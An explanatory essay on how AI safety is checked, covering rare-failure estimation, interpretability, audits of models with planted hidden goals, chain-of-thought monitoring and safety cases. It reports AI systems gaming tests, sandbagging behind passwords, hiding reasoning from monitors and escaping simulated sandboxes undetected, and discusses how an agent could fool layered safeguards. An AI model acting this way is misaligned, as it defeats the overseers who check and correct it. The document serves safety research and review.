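Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They create an unsafe version of the model by steering it, collect harmful answers from that version, and correct for how much more often it gives them than the original does.

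Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.002% of the time, which is 10,000 times less often. If the tester samples 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of an answer, so the estimate for the original is 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 0.002%. If the tester sampled 500 answers from the original instead, there would be a 99% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

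In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal values and a program that judges which answers are harmful. It works poorly if the unsafe version of the model fails differently from the original, because the tester may never see the original's typical failures.

Producing examples of those typical failures is a separate problem. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a deliberately easy version of it. They drew a billion short answers from a small model and picked 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour, such as using a swear word or a Chinese character. The rarest occurred about once in 100,000 answers. No method was both accurate and computationally efficient. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the examples differed a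 lot from those that occurred naturally. Training the model on natural examples worked better, but finding those examples meant drawing huge numbers of answers, which these methods are supposed to avoid.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will show some bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If the highest probability is written as 10^(−k), their method assumes that k shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

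Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^(−6) probability of producing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 and about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries and saw no failures would therefore have reason to expect that 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once every 60 attempts.

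One test of the method used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts depend on only the ten riskiest queries in a sample, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate.

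These forecasts covered increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses a day is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. An application with a bought signature comes from a different distribution than the bank's ordinary applications, so neither 900 nor 90,000 of those would have given any sign of it.

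## Inspecting a model's internals and its written reasoning

A tester can find a backdoor only by triggering it, which may take a secret key, but an inspector doesn't need to trigger it. Someone reading the payment program's code might notice the exception for $7,341.18 without requesting that amount. If hidden mechanisms in a neural network also leave recognisable traces, inspectors might find them before they do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a saboteur can hide some backdoors even from someone who has every weight. But dangerous behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be less well hidden.

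Inspectors can study a model's *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering.

### Probes, features and circuits

A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for one thing in a model's activations. Researchers who want to detect deception build one as follows:

1. They collect texts in which the model deceives somebody and texts in which it is honest.
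2. They run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer.
3. They find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted total is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones.
4. They calculate the same total for new texts and raise an alarm if it passes some threshold.

A probe learns from examples of what it is meant to detect, and it may learn to detect something else they have in common. If most of the deceptive texts are about money, it may detect money instead of deception. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

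Reading single units rarely works, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Models seem to store more concepts than they have units by representing each concept as a direction in the space of unit activations. For example, two units can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, and the concepts are easy to distinguish as long as only one is active at a time.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to recover these concepts. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while leaving nearly all of the list at zero, so each feature tends to stand for something specific. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "criticism of governments".

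Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can reveal things nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues also list its known faults. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining from a different random start can produce different features.

Researchers use *circuit tracing* to study how features combine to produce an answer. They replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from features, run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They discard the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram, which they then test by changing a feature in the original model.

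In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram of the model's computation contained features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but it covers only one prompt.

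### Audits with a planted secret

Researchers test whether such tools help by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In an early audit of this kind, three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught half the models their behaviour through sample conversations and half through invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a harsher one for the rest.

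The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many openings of plain text, which the model continues | 58.0% |
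| Another AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes many first words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools inspects the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of governments. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

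Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such tools better.

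The training method mattered as much as the tool. For models that learned from conversations and received the harsher training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a future system might come to hide something. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model.

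These success rates also come from a test that favored the auditor. It had ten guesses, and every model had a hidden behavior, so it could not wrongly flag a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

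With 160 person-hours and no permission to train the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. It judged all three innocent models guilty and missed one of the guilty ones. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

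These results can't give a reliable detection rate, because only one team tried to detect the sandbaggers and there were only ten models, including those from a practice round. The sandbaggers were also built to escape detection. The most useful finding was that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbaggers, but a developer who only wants an accurate score doesn't need to identify them.

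### Reasoning that people can read

Reading a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, takes no special tools. An agent that intends to get around a spending limit may write down its plan. Developers therefore use a second AI system, called a monitor, to read an agent's reasoning, its actions or both.

A model's written reasoning is good evidence only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters, and the UK's AI Security Institute reports that this is becoming less true. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

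AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A plan that a student could work out in half an hour might leave no trace in the model's written reasoning.

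Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models that were told to do this, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to try, as Mythos did in 64% of its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so watching actions still helps, especially when misbehaviour takes many steps.

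The decline in monitorability may be hard to reverse because it comes partly from ordinary progress. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

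Telling a model about a monitor can also change what it writes. When OpenAI told its agents that they were being monitored, they wrote noticeably less reasoning, which leaves the monitor less evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Written reasoning can omit factors that influence a model's answer, even when the model can't solve the problem without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports this for four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On difficult medical diagnoses that required written reasoning, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the models almost never mentioned it.

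Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding models for reasoning that helps an observer predict their behavior improved monitorability, both in models that had become hard to monitor and in ones that had not. It is unclear whether the improvement lasts through further training or holds up against a model that tries to evade the monitor. The reward also can't help with a conclusion that the model reaches in its activations and never needs to write.

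### When inspectors find nothing

If inspectors search a neural network that handles payments and find no signs of deception, it may still be deceptive, because their tools may have missed the relevant part. Inspectors who have labelled 900 features don't know how much of the network's computation those features account for, so they can't tell how much is left to check, as they could by counting the unread lines of an ordinary program.

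An inspection that finds no problems would be much more informative if we knew how much of the model remained unexplained. One way to measure this is to replace part of a model with its explanation and see how much worse the model performs. OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 in 2024 by passing its activations through a sparse autoencoder. The modified model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used features to build a replacement for an 18-layer language model, and it predicted the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. In both cases, the explanation omitted a lot of what the original model was using.

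A high score on such a measure would still not be enough to establish safety. A stand-in for the payment program that left out the exception for $7,341.18 would match the original on all but one of 4.3 billion requests. The measure has to reflect the worst that the unexplained part could do.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used a program called a verifier, which takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the bound becomes weak but not false, because the verifier checks everything against the weights.

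The models were small transformers with one attention layer that had learned to name the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. Without running or analyzing the model, one can prove only that its accuracy is at least 0%.

An explanation allows something in between. Suppose the model gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to most. A simplified proof would check two things:

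1. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, how much more attention does the larger one get?
2. For each number, how strongly does copying it favour the right answer over the 63 wrong ones?

If the attention gap is large enough to outweigh the worst effect of the other three numbers, the model must be right. This takes thousands of checks instead of millions, but the proof has to use the worst case for anything left unchecked. If 41 and 42 get nearly equal attention, the proof may fail to guarantee the answer for lists that contain both, even though the model gets most of them right. The guaranteed accuracy is then lower than the actual accuracy.

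Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter bounds. The tightness of the bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a way to judge accuracy and simplicity together. But Gross and colleagues could not shorten the copying part of the proof much, and they learned nothing essentially new about the models from the proofs.

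Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and checking it was three times as fast as trying every input. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, even though they had seemed convincing.

A guarantee that covers 95% of the lists of four numbers would leave about 839,000 lists on which the model might do anything, so it wouldn't guarantee safety. To rule out even one harmful exception, an inspector would need a bound that covers every input.

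The main obstacle to proving such bounds for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small differences between the explanation and the weights that follow no pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, each adding or subtracting 0.01 from the result. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. Unless the cancellation is checked, though, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. Over several layers, this can make a bound useless.

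### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to replace such proofs with *heuristic arguments*, which assume that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the 1,000 errors, a heuristic argument would give an estimated total of around 0.3. This estimate could be wrong, and finding a pattern in the signs would be a reason to revise it.

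The method calculates how a network's activations are distributed at each layer without running any inputs through the network. One example is a tiny network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)), where x and y each follow a standard normal distribution.

1. ReLU(x) has an average of 0.399 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 0.341. The same is true of ReLU(y).
2. Since x and y are independent, the difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
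3. If the difference also followed a bell curve, its ReLU would have an average of 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.33.

The true average is 0.28. The estimate is too high because it assumes the difference follows a bell curve, when in fact the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, whenever x and y are both negative. Tracking how the distribution departs from a bell curve improves the estimate. In a wide network, each total adds up many terms, which usually brings its distribution closer to a bell curve.

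In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested this method at ARC on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The method beat ordinary sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, sampling takes longer than the method by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the units apply a polynomial instead of ReLU.

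The advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Ruling out one-in-a-billion failures by testing takes billions of clean trials, but a calculation from the weights can estimate their probability without observing one. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually train networks to reduce these estimates directly, making catastrophic failures much less likely.

So far the method needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs. That may be possible for board games or simulated environments, but nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. The networks in the main experiments also had random weights, which are the easy case because they are independent of one another. Training coordinates the weights, and a mechanism that recognised $7,341.18 would make several units depend on each other in a way that an estimate that assumed independence would miss. To estimate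 how such a network behaves, a person or an algorithm would first have to find that dependence, which is also what features and circuits are meant to reveal.

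## Combining partial evidence in a safety case

No method described so far can show on its own that an AI system is safe. A proof may cover only the payment program, a test only invoices like the ones tested, and an inspection only labelled features. A *safety case* combines this partial evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, where engineers work out how each part of a design could fail and show that a barrier or a backup deals with each failure. Lee and colleagues explain that such a case mostly holds until the design changes, because the same inputs produce the same outputs. But a company that builds on another firm's AI model may not know when that model changes.

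Lee and colleagues describe a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a proof or test results, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. A top claim usually rests on several sub-claims.

### An invoice agent with three safeguards

Suppose the payment company lets an AI agent propose payments. Each one must then pass three safeguards: a program that compares the invoice with the order, a second AI that reads the agent's reasoning, and a clerk. The company's top claim is that there is less than a 1% chance of any wrong payment getting through in the next three months. It has three sub-claims:

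1. No payment reaches the bank without passing all three safeguards. The evidence is a proof about the payment program's code.
2. The agent will propose no more than about three wrong payments. It handled 10,000 test invoices without a mistake, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%, and the company expects another 10,000 invoices in the period.
3. The safeguards together miss only 0.1% of wrong payments. Each missed 10% of the wrong payments that the company planted as a test, and 10% of 10% of 10% is 0.1%.

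The expected number of wrong payments that get through is then 3 × 0.001, so the chance of at least one is about 0.3%. The second sub-claim holds only with 95% confidence, so the company can be at most 95% confident in its conclusion.

The third sub-claim also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, meaning that a payment that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the next. The result depends heavily on this:

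| How the safeguards fail | Wrong payments that all three miss | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% of wrong payments fool all three, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Always on the same payments | 10% | 26% |

Each safeguard misses 10% of wrong payments in every row, so testing the safeguards separately can't show which row is right. In the second row, the wrong payments that no safeguard can catch might be those backed by a well-forged order. They are rare, but they make up more than nine-tenths of the wrong payments that get through, enough to make the top claim false.

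The company could test the safeguards together. If it planted 3,000 wrong payments and at least one safeguard caught each of them, the rule of three would put the joint miss rate below 0.1%. But this estimate holds only if the planted payments resemble the ones the agent would propose. An agent that wanted to steal could look for wrong payments that fool all three safeguards and propose only those. The joint miss rate would then be 100%, so even the 10% in the last row is not an upper limit.

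Nuclear engineers also have to allow for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that disables every backup generator. They can use records to estimate how often floods happen, but no such records exist for how often a new AI system will search for a weakness. The agent may also be able to create a shared weakness. If the second AI and the clerk both read the agent's explanations, one misleading explanation could fool both.

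### Inability, control and alignment

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three usual arguments that an AI system is safe. The *inability* argument is that the model could not cause the harm. The *control* argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, and the *alignment* argument is that the model would not try.

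One line of argument can support another. The company could defend its third sub-claim, which is about control, by showing that the agent can't work out how to fool the safeguards. It would then have to show that the agent wasn't hiding this ability.

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when Google used it internally:

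1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, judging by its results on tests designed to measure them.

A team that included Barrett and Bloomfield spent about four person-months reviewing this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for being unusually explicit about its structure but disputes both steps.

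The reviewers argue against the first step by citing a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. The damage required no stealth, only that one bad change be accepted. This was an accident, but a scheming model could presumably do similar damage with a change that looked like an honest mistake. Their other example, faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set that threshold because DeepMind had not defined one.

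On the second step, they found moderate evidence that the model lacked the stealth abilities of top humans on DeepMind's tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. This does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but the argument does not rule out harm that requires little stealth.

### Reusing the argument at RobotCorp

Barrett and colleagues then asked whether a customer could reuse DeepMind's case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

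DeepMind's safety case was little help to RobotCorp because it assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. It also covered only severe harm, whereas RobotCorp considers a single death or a loss of more than $10 million unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument was arguably a control argument, because it depended on people watching the model.

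They therefore drafted a control case. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allotted a quarter of this risk, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Testing alone could not establish that figure, since the rule of three would require 120,000 three-month trials without a failure. Two safeguards that each failed one time in 200 would be enough, but only if they failed independently.

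A robot controlled by an AI agent could have two safeguards, checks on the agent's code and physical limits that no software can override. These are more likely to be independent than two people's reviews of the same code, because a mechanical limit on an arm's force works however well the agent has disguised its code. The robot might still do harm within that limit, for instance by mixing up laboratory samples.

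The code checks must also be independent of one another. Reviewers would first read each change without the agent's explanation, and different tools would analyse the code on systems that the agent can't alter. Another check would look for attacks spread over several changes. But if the agent had helped write the tools, they might all miss the same things.

Most of the evidence for these checks is marked "to be gathered". The team could not justify using the agent, so it considered instead whether RobotCorp should pay for further work on the safeguards. That was a sensible use of the safety case, because it showed the company what it would have to find out before using the agent.

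Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a safety case with each model, as suppliers of railway and car components do. The case would list the conditions under which its claims hold and the known ways the model can fail. Lee and colleagues offer templates for common situations, such as when an AI system replaces a human process that nobody certified. The developer then argues that the new system is no worse than the old one. This is easier to test than absolute safety, but it helps little with a superintelligence because no existing process resembles one.

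### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind about its own models. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims that mix the three lines of argument. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and others are that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The claims use phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of probabilities, so readers can't combine them as in the invoice example.

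Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Evidence, like safeguards, can have a shared weakness. This one could weaken several claims at once, because tests of what a model can do and tests of how it behaves both fail if the model acts differently when tested.

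METR, which has reviewed several of these reports, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). But it found several sub-claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence that a model doesn't cause harm whenever it can, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a better opportunity.

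In May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

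The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that calling this about 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2. METR still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk was low.

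The difference between "below 2" and "about 2" mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

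### When a case expires

An inability argument fails once the model gains the ability. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that developers are trying to add some of these abilities, since an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. They recommend that every such case specify what observation would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working soon for the most capable models, and cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

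Anthropic's February argument about automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview, as METR notes. Anthropic assessed that model's alignment risks separately in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April. An earlier pilot report claimed to cover future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Covering future models lets an argument apply for longer, but somebody still has to notice when a model falls outside the scope.

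A control argument can stop being valid even if the model doesn't change. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse, and Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A safety case that assumes a safeguard is running therefore needs up-to-date evidence that the safeguard is running.

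RobotCorp's case applies to a particular model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code, but it can't add code to the product until the company repeats the checks. If an agent rewrote itself every day and the checks took a week, it would never regain that permission. A modification gate could keep some of the case current, for example by requiring a proof that each new version still can't bypass the safeguards. But the company would still have to re-estimate how often the new version fails and check whether the safeguards still fail independently.

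### Who attacks the argument

A developer that writes its own safety case has a commercial interest in concluding that the system is safe, and people who expect a system to be safe tend to look for evidence that it is. To counter this confirmation bias, the reviewers of DeepMind's case followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

Outsiders could challenge DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro because DeepMind had published its assumptions. If it had said only that the model was safe, neither CrowdStrike's update nor the missing survey answer that METR found would have counted against a specific claim. A safety case may begin as advocacy, but writing it down gives outsiders specific statements to refute.

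How much outside reviewers can refute depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of the August report's misalignment section but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's study of acceleration was redacted, so readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

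AI may also help write the case. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system could produce a coherent argument that nobody at the company understands, or leave out a hazard. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a system should be able to defend its safety case without help from AI. They would also list what they don't understand and mark each item the decision depends on. For each marked item, they would have to resolve it, rely on somebody with good grounds for trusting it, or withhold approval. The team designed tests of this understanding but has not yet tried them. For a superintelligence, the list might include most of how the system works. Approval would then depend on whether people could understand and trust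 the safeguards without that knowledge.
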